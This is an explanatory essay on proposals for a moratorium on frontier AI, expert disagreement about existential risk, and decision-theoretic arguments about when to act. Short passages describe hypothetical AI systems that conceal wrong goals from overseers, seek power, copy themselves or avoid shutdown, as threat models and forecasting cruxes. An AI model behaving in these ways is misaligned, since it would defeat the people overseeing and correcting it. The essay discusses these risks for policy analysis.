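# A moratorium on advanced AI: feasibility without expert agreement, and the case for acting early

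## What a moratorium on advanced AI would restrict

A moratorium on advanced AI is a binding halt to, or cap on, a defined part of the work that produces the most capable AI systems. It may last for a fixed period or until a stated condition is met, and people often call a short one a "pause". It targets frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, when the best-known early call for a moratorium used it as a yardstick, but far stronger models have since replaced it. Supporters and opponents can easily misunderstand each other, because "moratorium" can mean a six-month break in training, a stop to building data centres, or a ban on a kind of AI that nobody has yet built.

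### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers choose the model's general structure, gather data and start an automated process called training, which adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the ones they want. For a language model, most of training consists of repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text across a large part of what people have written. Later stages reward the model for useful answers and finished tasks. Because training sets the weights, a developer who finds a fault in the model cannot fix it by correcting a line of code. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of weights in the hundreds of billions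 to trillions, and stress that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice.

Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Scher and colleagues put this at about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so one chip would need more than a century to train that model, and a thousand would need six or seven weeks. Developers therefore install thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which provide power, cooling and fast connections between chips. The hardware is expensive (sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025), and its supply chain has few firms.

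Compute is only one of the two inputs. The other is research, and in particular algorithmic progress: improvements in method that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. A company with the same chips and better methods gets a better model. AI systems now do part of this research themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. (Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading American developers.)

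AI models need chips for training and for inference, which means running the trained model each time someone uses it. The same machines can often do both. A rule restricting hardware or the buildings that house it would therefore affect a hospital that uses AI as well as a laboratory training the next model, unless inspectors can tell the two uses apart.

Few organisations can pay for all this. The main developers include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone.

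Some proposals concern only superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially all intellectual work. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence, which usually means performance at about the human level across all domains. The distinction matters less than it seems to, because a human-level system could take over AI research and might quickly reach superintelligence. President Trump gave the term a broader meaning in September 2026, when he issued an executive order that rebrands AI in general as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Proposals to ban superintelligence do not use the word in this broader sense.

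### The proposals since 2023

The six-month proposal came from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale technological risks. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter has 31,810 signatures, but the companies went on training.

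Future of Life Institute staff drafted the open letter in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) conceded that the oversight it wanted would take longer than six months to build, but defended the pause as a way to channel political will towards it. Critics objected to the deadline. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* predicted that as the deadline approached, some people would want to extend the moratorium, others to lift it, and others to write different rules, and that companies could not plan for any of these outcomes. Most later proposals for a halt replace the date with an exit condition, an event or finding that would end the moratorium. This gives companies no more certainty, but it at least lets everyone know in advance what will be disputed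 when the moratorium is due to end.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. A month later Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published a full draft of an international agreement. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

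The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, would instead stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress has legislated on AI's dangers. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office described this as a "reasonable pause" to AI development.

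Calls for pacing, which means slowing progress without stopping it, followed in the summer. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but were not asking anyone to do so yet. Amodei's essay came in September. Around the same time, more than 60 organisations and experts demanded a global halt to frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

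### What each type forbids and what it leaves legal

A training cap is a legal upper limit on the compute that a developer may use to train one model. The 2023 letter amounted to a request for a cap at the level of GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute explained that a pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold, since most researchers regard total training compute as a good proxy for a model's power. Smaller training runs and the use of systems already on the market would stay legal. Scher and colleagues would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took, which would prohibit new training runs of a size that several developers had reached by 2025. As methods improve, the same compute produces a more capable model, so a cap that looks strict in one year may be loose a few years later. Brookings raised a version of this problem in 2023, asking whether a moratorium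 would cover only the training of large systems or also the techniques that might make powerful AI possible with less training.

A halt to new data centres acts earlier in the process. Sanders's bill defines an AI data centre in two ways. The first is by use, as a site that develops or runs AI models at scale. The second is by equipment, as a site with a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts that also has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. Nobody could start or continue building or upgrading such a site. Existing centres could keep running, and all training and research inside them would stay legal, including the training of a model larger than any before it. The bill would limit the growth of American computing capacity but not its use, and the limit would apply to capacity for everyday AI services as much as to capacity for new models. The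 bill does not define "upgrading", which could matter a good deal because an owner can multiply a site's computing power by replacing old chips with new ones, without any new construction.

The conditions for ending the moratorium are demanding. Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before their release, establish policies that prevent job displacement and share the gains with workers, and protect electricity customers, local communities and the environment. It would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

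Limits on chips govern who may hold or receive the hardware. Under the same bill, the Secretary of Commerce would prohibit the export of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Scher and colleagues would bring every large group of AI chips into monitored facilities, where they could keep running existing models, while small clusters could stay in private hands. Chip limits rarely amount to a moratorium by themselves, but they make a training cap enforceable, since a government that knows where the chips are can check what their owners do with them. The practicality of this was already in dispute in 2023, when Brookings argued that computing power, unlike uranium, is easy to obtain and has endless innocent uses, so violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. Scher and colleagues reply,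 in effect, that frontier training needs thousands of costly, specialised chips. Both descriptions are fair at different scales, since anyone can rent enough compute for a small model, but very few can assemble enough for a frontier model without suppliers and power companies noticing.

A cap on compute would not stop methods from improving, so Scher and colleagues would also ban certain research. The ban would cover work on AI algorithms that leads towards superintelligence, and work that would undermine the agreement's checks (a technique for training large models on scattered consumer hardware would be one example). They describe the ban as narrow but expect that it may widen. Other science would stay legal, including science that uses today's AI. Unlike a rule about machines, the ban would forbid people to pursue certain questions. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked laboratories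 to turn their research towards making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret, but did not propose a research ban.

People who sign a call to ban only superintelligence may be asking for one of the broadest sets of controls, although the demand sounds the narrowest. Every present product could stay on sale under such a ban, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers welcome AI tools that help to solve pressing problems. But the ban prohibits a result, whereas a cap or a building stop prohibits an act that an inspector can observe. Nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, or what scale of training would make a model dangerous. A legislature would therefore have to translate the ban into rules about chips, training or research. Scher and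 colleagues offer their draft as one such translation, and it combines nearly all the restrictions described above, though looser translations are possible.

Pacing would restrict the least. Amodei writes that it does not mean halting model training or technical progress; companies would take the time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His most concrete proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a markedly stronger new model to improve its future ones. That rule by itself would still allow other uses of the new model. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that even on generous assumptions such a period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about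 two months, with high uncertainty in both directions. Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei rejects that course, calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", so support for pacing is poor evidence of support for a moratorium.

### The claims in dispute

The case for an early moratorium rests on three claims. Each claim needs stronger support for a research ban, which would restrict people's freedom a great deal, than for a waiting period, which would restrict it only a little.

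One claim is that governments can adopt a moratorium while experts still disagree about the danger. The Future of Life Institute assumed this in 2023, when its staff wrote that they did not think full consensus on all the difficult issues was possible. But a halt has certain and immediate drawbacks, experts dispute its benefit, and even Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist.

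One argument for an early moratorium is that it can work with less intrusive controls, which reach fewer people, require less disclosure and forbid less. As long as frontier training needs thousands of chips in large buildings, inspectors have few places to watch. As methods improve and hardware spreads, smaller and better-hidden groups could reach the same capability, and a government that waited would have to watch many more people. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder the longer states delay. Yet their draft agreement, which they think would suffice if states adopted it today, already includes continuing physical access to chips for inspectors and legal limits on research, so even an early moratorium may be intrusive.

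The last claim is that the loss of privacy and freedom is acceptable, given what an uncontrolled race might do to both. The doubt is that an authority able to locate every large group of chips and police a field of research could also serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues admit this risk but judge it smaller than the risk of continuing on the present course.

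## How far experts disagree about AI risk

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Most experts fall in between, and the survey result that newspapers usually repeat, a 5% chance of human extinction, is the middle of a very wide range of estimates.

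### The survey of 2,778 researchers

The 5% comes from a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues put most questions to a random subset, so many results rest on several hundred answers.

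They asked about extinction in three ways, and each respondent saw only one version.

| What is the probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from... | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

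The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. People asked the second question, about extinction from losing control of AI, gave a median twice as high as those asked the first, about extinction from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability cannot exceed the first. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the most likely explanation is that naming a concrete danger made it seem more probable.

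Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question. Assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they divided 100% probability among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and one in ten gave at least 25%. Most (64%) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in October 2025 with the same headline results.

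### What had changed by 2026

Estimates of the risk hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of this survey. The medians for the two extinction questions asked in both years stayed at 5% and 10%. But researchers expected faster progress in the second round. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060, and fourteen months later they gave the same odds for 2047.

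Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, alongside a group of superforecasters, people who were very accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both groups came to expect AI to have a greater impact by 2040. On a ten-level scale that has electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had expected less impact, moved further, though 74% of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

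In May and June 2026, the panel forecast catastrophic risks for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. People disagree less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

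It is hard to tell whether experts have become more worried. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity, and its staff later summarised the results with Hadshar. The median AI expert gave a catastrophe of the same size a 12% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it about 2%. The 2026 figures fall in a similar range, but the newer panel has different members and its forecasts depend on the scenario. Even less is known about what Chinese experts think. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a joint survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks and their remedies. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, with views converging later as the risks become more apparent.

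### Four disagreements behind one figure

Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, when dangerous systems will arrive, whether safety methods will be ready by then, and whether a moratorium would help. Those who give the same probability of catastrophe may still disagree on the other three questions. The last question matters most for policy, and a probability of extinction gives no information about it.

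Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary widely, even within one survey. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered an easier target, an affordable system that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in their occupations. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050, and a 25% chance that it would come after 2065. Someone who expects the danger in the 2060s can take it seriously and still see no use for a halt in the 2020s.

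After reading a summary of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI pursue what people actually want, 54% of Grace and colleagues' respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. While 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn an AI system's true reasons for a choice.

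Opinions about safeguards can change a risk estimate several-fold. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median specialist thought the risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test, but that safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA could bring it back to about 0.4%. People who accept all three numbers can still disagree about the danger if they disagree about whether governments and companies will adopt the safeguards. The 2026 panel split in a similar way over whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

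Grace and colleagues came closest to asking about a moratorium when they asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. About 35% preferred a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one, and only 4.8% chose "much slower". Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of a rival pulling ahead cannot explain the reluctance. More people put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10% or higher than wanted to slow down, so some who saw a serious danger must have preferred the current pace or a faster one. However, respondents were giving their preferences in 2023, and they were not asked to judge a binding halt.

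People who are very worried about AI also disagree with each other, as Amodei and Lifland do over a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recounts that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the 2026 World Economic Forum that slower development would be better, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Predicting that governments will act is also different from judging that they should. The median expert on the institute's panel gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, but that figure does not measure how many of the panel would approve.

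### Why argument changes few minds

If experts disagreed mainly because they had read different things, discussion should bring them closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people in an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The "concerned" participants were experts in the field, and their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, had a median of 0.12%.

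The two sides exchanged arguments and looked for cruxes, which the study defined as the questions answerable by 2030 that would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to one of their top questions to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point. Neither side moved substantially towards the other during the project. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later presented the study in a peer-reviewed journal. The journalist Dylan Matthews reasonably concluded that missing information could not be the cause of the disagreement, since so much exposure to the other side's case would then have changed people's views more.

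The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause severe harm in the next thousand years, which included a major fall in population or well-being as well as extinction. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) calls this one of the project's most thought-provoking results. The result suggests that many sceptics disagree more about how soon AI could be dangerous than about whether it could be, although the thousand-year question also counted outcomes milder than extinction. The institute chose participants for their disagreement, so the study is a better guide to people firmly on either side than to the many experts with no settled view.

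Field tried a shorter intervention with a less committed group. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Worry rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

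The answers fell into two clusters. People in one see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Across the whole sample, 35% agreed that we can always turn off such an AI, and 51% agreed that AI would develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents were closer to agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with 77% saying yes. But 43% said that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements.

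Field thinks unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. About 63% of his respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation could also run the other way, because people who find an argument implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The readings changed few minds, which also counts against Field's explanation, although reading a text for five minutes is very different from knowing the literature.

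### The main positions

The case for alarm starts with developers training AI systems to pursue goals over longer and longer tasks. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources. Developers cannot read a system's goals from its weights, so they may not notice that training has produced the wrong ones, and a system more capable than its overseers could conceal the fault. In the outlook that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* calls the "AI 2027 worldview", automating AI research leads to a surge in capabilities, which would leave people little time to discover a mistake. None of these steps needs to be certain, since even a 5% chance of extinction would be extraordinary. The weakest step may be the one from being capable to seeking power. When Grace and colleagues asked which of eleven traits at least some leading AI systems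 would have by 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the fullest sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, not to suggest that it is unimportant. They argue that what a model can do in a laboratory takes time to change the world, because companies first have to build reliable products and other organisations then have to reorganise their work around them, which took decades with electricity. In fields such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further. They therefore expect society to have time to notice problems and correct them.

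They also separate intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI system has as much power as people give it, and a business has good reason not to entrust important decisions to a system that has failed at minor ones. In their view people can control AI without first solving alignment, by restricting what a system may access, monitoring it and building in automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other hazardous machinery. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than stake policy on one of them. (They also object to restricting who may build powerful AI, partly because of what enforcement would require.)

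The 2026 panel gives this view some support. Among experts who answered in both years, 53% now think AI will most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, with an impact on the level of electricity's. But the experts as a group also put a 35% chance on a larger impact. And the obstacles to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers or regulators. The two camps could agree about AI adoption in hospitals and banks and still disagree about catastrophe, because the worried side expects the decisive changes to happen in AI companies' own research.

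Other experts object to the emphasis on extinction. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) finds that nearly all critics of the 2023 open letters thought the letters neglected the harm AI was already doing. Some accused signatories of trying to shut out competitors, and others pointed out that several signatories ran the companies that could have paused. People who hold this view may want strict regulation and still think extinction unlikely. Many AI researchers share their worries. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

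### How much weight the numbers can bear

No group is expert in every part of the question. Researchers who build AI know the technology but have no special skill in forecasting or predicting how governments will respond. Superforecasters have that skill, but they developed it mostly on questions that resolved within a few years. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but many chose the work because they were already worried. Those in Field's sample (about ten people at most) also knew less than other respondents about some technical parts of machine learning.

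Survey results depend on who chooses to respond as well as who is invited. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that unconcerned researchers might not have opened the survey, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* brought the criticism to a wider public. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Stronger evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which makes it unlikely that people already committed to worrying about AI produced the result. Self-selection can have a very large effect in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% from an audience at Harvard that was asked nearly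 the same question before the event.

The effects of wording are harder to dismiss. Grace and colleagues asked in one version of a question when machines could do every task, and in another when they could do every occupation. The date for even odds was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and their answers may depend less on wording, but a difference between 2% and 5% in such surveys means very little.

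Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, though nobody can have a track record on human extinction. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the near-term predictions from its 2022 tournament. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the AI advances that occurred had been given an average probability of 9.7% by superforecasters and 24.6% by experts. Most of the biosecurity forecasters expected AI to match expert virologists only after 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated that an OpenAI model already could.

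These misses weaken the case for relying on late dates and are some evidence for the experts over the superforecasters. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because counting only the advances that happened favors anyone who expects many, and because a person can be right about how fast AI will improve but wrong about whether it will escape control. Grace treats the survey's probabilities as rough estimates that need closer study, and adds that governments have to rely on such guesses, since a decision to let development continue also depends on a view of where it will lead.

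## Whether disagreement is a reason to wait

Governments that wait for experts to agree before restricting AI, as many people think they should, may end up with a worse outcome than if they had acted early. How much the disagreement matters depends on how large a moratorium's downsides would be and how much of the danger it would remove.

### When a moratorium pays

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without a moratorium, and e the share of that risk that a moratorium would remove. L is the loss from a catastrophe. D is the loss from delay, which includes the benefits of better AI that people would miss and the burden of enforcement. L and D must be in the same unit, whether money, lives or something broader.

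Without a moratorium, the expected loss is p·L. With one, it is p·(1 − e)·L from the remaining risk, plus D. The moratorium therefore saves p·e·L and costs D, and it pays when

p·e·L > D.

Dividing both sides by e·L gives the threshold p* = D/(e·L). A government that wants to minimize its expected losses should adopt the moratorium if p is above p*.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause losses of 1,000 units, and a moratorium would cause losses of 50 but halve the risk of catastrophe. The moratorium is worthwhile if p, the probability of catastrophe without it, exceeds a threshold of 50/(0.5 × 1,000), or 10%. An expert who puts p at 1% expects the moratorium to prevent losses of 5 units and should oppose it. An expert who puts p at 40% expects it to prevent losses of 200 and should support it. If the moratorium caused losses of only 2 units, the threshold would be 0.4% and both experts should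 support it, even though they would still disagree as much about the danger. Their disagreement affects the decision only when the threshold lies between their two estimates.

| Cost of delay (D) | Moratorium removes 50% of the risk | Moratorium removes 10% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | p* = 0.4%: both support it | p* = 2%: they disagree |
| 50 | p* = 10%: they disagree | p* = 50%: both oppose it |
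| 250 | p* = 50%: both oppose it | p* is above 100%: nobody should support it |

Opinions about e and D can therefore matter as much as opinions about p. Two people who both put the danger at 40% should reach opposite conclusions if one expects a moratorium to halve the risk and the other expects widespread cheating. If a halt by careful developers let careless ones take the lead, e could even be negative, and no estimate of the danger would justify a moratorium.

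An official who trusts both experts equally should use the average of their estimates, 20.5%, because the expected loss rises in proportion to p. With a threshold of 10%, the official should adopt the moratorium even though one expert considers the danger slight. The same applies to surveys. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median of 5% is below a 10% threshold, but the mean of about 16% is above it. Because expected loss depends on the mean, the answers of a minority of very worried respondents could be enough to justify a moratorium.

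Scher and colleagues argue that L is so large that the dispute over p hardly matters. They call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks 10% is too low to bother with, but it has no bearing on e. It is also imperfect because a nuclear plant that takes precautions still supplies electricity, whereas a halt would withhold advanced AI itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge lost benefits from AI among the drawbacks of a halt, along with the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets.

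Counting all future generations would make L even larger and push the threshold towards zero. But a moratorium might also have catastrophic effects, for example by helping an authoritarian government entrench itself, and counting future generations would magnify those effects too. A very large L makes it more important to get the sign of e right, but it does not show that the sign is positive.

### What a government can gain by waiting to learn

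The threshold rule assumes that the government decides once, with the information it has now. If it can learn more and decide later, disagreement may be a reason to keep its options open. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced what economists now call quasi-option value, the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment.

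The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner can either keep or clear for farming. Suppose farming would bring 50 units now and 50 later. The standing forest would bring 10 now and, with equal odds, either 150 later if it turns out to contain valuable species or 10 if it does not.

1. Clearing the forest now brings 100.
2. Committing now to keep it forever brings 10 plus an average of 80, or 90 in total. If these were the only options, the owner should clear it.
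3. Waiting brings 10 now, and the owner then finds out what the forest contains. If it is worth 150, the owner keeps it. If it is worth 10, the owner clears it and earns 50 from farming. The average result is 10 + 75 + 25, or 110.

Waiting is therefore the best choice, even though clearing looked better than keeping. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, measure the quasi-option value as the value of keeping the forest when the owner can use later information minus the value of keeping it when the owner can't, which here is 110 − 90 = 20. The OECD prefers to count only the 10 gained over the best immediate commitment. An owner who ignores the possibility of learning will always underrate the case for waiting, but clearing can still be the right choice if farming brings in enough to outweigh the value of the information.

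The argument holds only if there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and a real prospect of learning. If nobody will know more in five years, a five-year delay gains nothing. Quasi-option value can also be small. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica where it mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. Disputes about L and D may likewise matter more for AI than the details of timing.

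Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a technology such as AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

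A sector should switch once the extra output from switching exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the product of the current risk of a disaster, the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the lasting damage if it could not. Sectors should therefore switch gradually, starting with the least dangerous while the most dangerous wait. The pace is usually slow at first and faster later.

In their numerical illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of a disaster, arriving after 20 years on average. They also assume damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. With these numbers, 20 years without a disaster would lower the chance of one from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the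 technology improves faster because, in their model, the damage grows with the technology's power, and most of the benefits of fast growth lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be small compared with the output.

The model gives more support to restricting dangerous uses of AI than to stopping its development. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it, so the planner can gain time without giving up progress. The disaster also does serious damage that society survives, which makes the model a poor guide to extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution with the results and say that nobody knows the true values of the main parameters.

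### When continuing teaches more

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes. If they can learn only by using the technology, the same reasoning can favour going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann compare drilling for oil with protecting a habitat. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out what is there, but biologists can study a habitat without anyone building on it. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger where development is the only source of information. How much development this justifies depends on how much is needed to learn what people want to know, and a few wells may be enough.

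Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, works this out for AI in a two-period model. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it does damage of 4 per period. Adopting it for one period has an expected value of 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, so a regulator who expected to learn nothing would refuse. But full adoption reveals any harm, and the regulator can then withdraw the technology. The 70% chance that AI proves harmless and brings another benefit of 1 is worth 0.63 if the regulator discounts the second period by 10%. This raises the total expected value to 0.43, so adopting AI is better than refusing it.

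If the regulator cannot withdraw the technology, the second period after full adoption has an expected value of −0.2, and the total falls to −0.38. Gans finds that a partial first step may then be best at some levels of risk. He mainly has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and correct, but learning by experience does not help if the first clear evidence is an irreversible catastrophe.

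The argument for continuing is stronger when it concerns experiments on systems that people can still control. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made it in a debate, published by Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, with Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Ball said that researchers cannot find out by speculating whether superintelligence is safe, and have to build at least large parts of it in a constrained setting. Under a ban, only an authorised group could do this, and Ball fears that the group would become a dangerous monopoly. Tests on weaker systems would still teach researchers something, but it is unclear whether those lessons would hold for a system that people cannot control.

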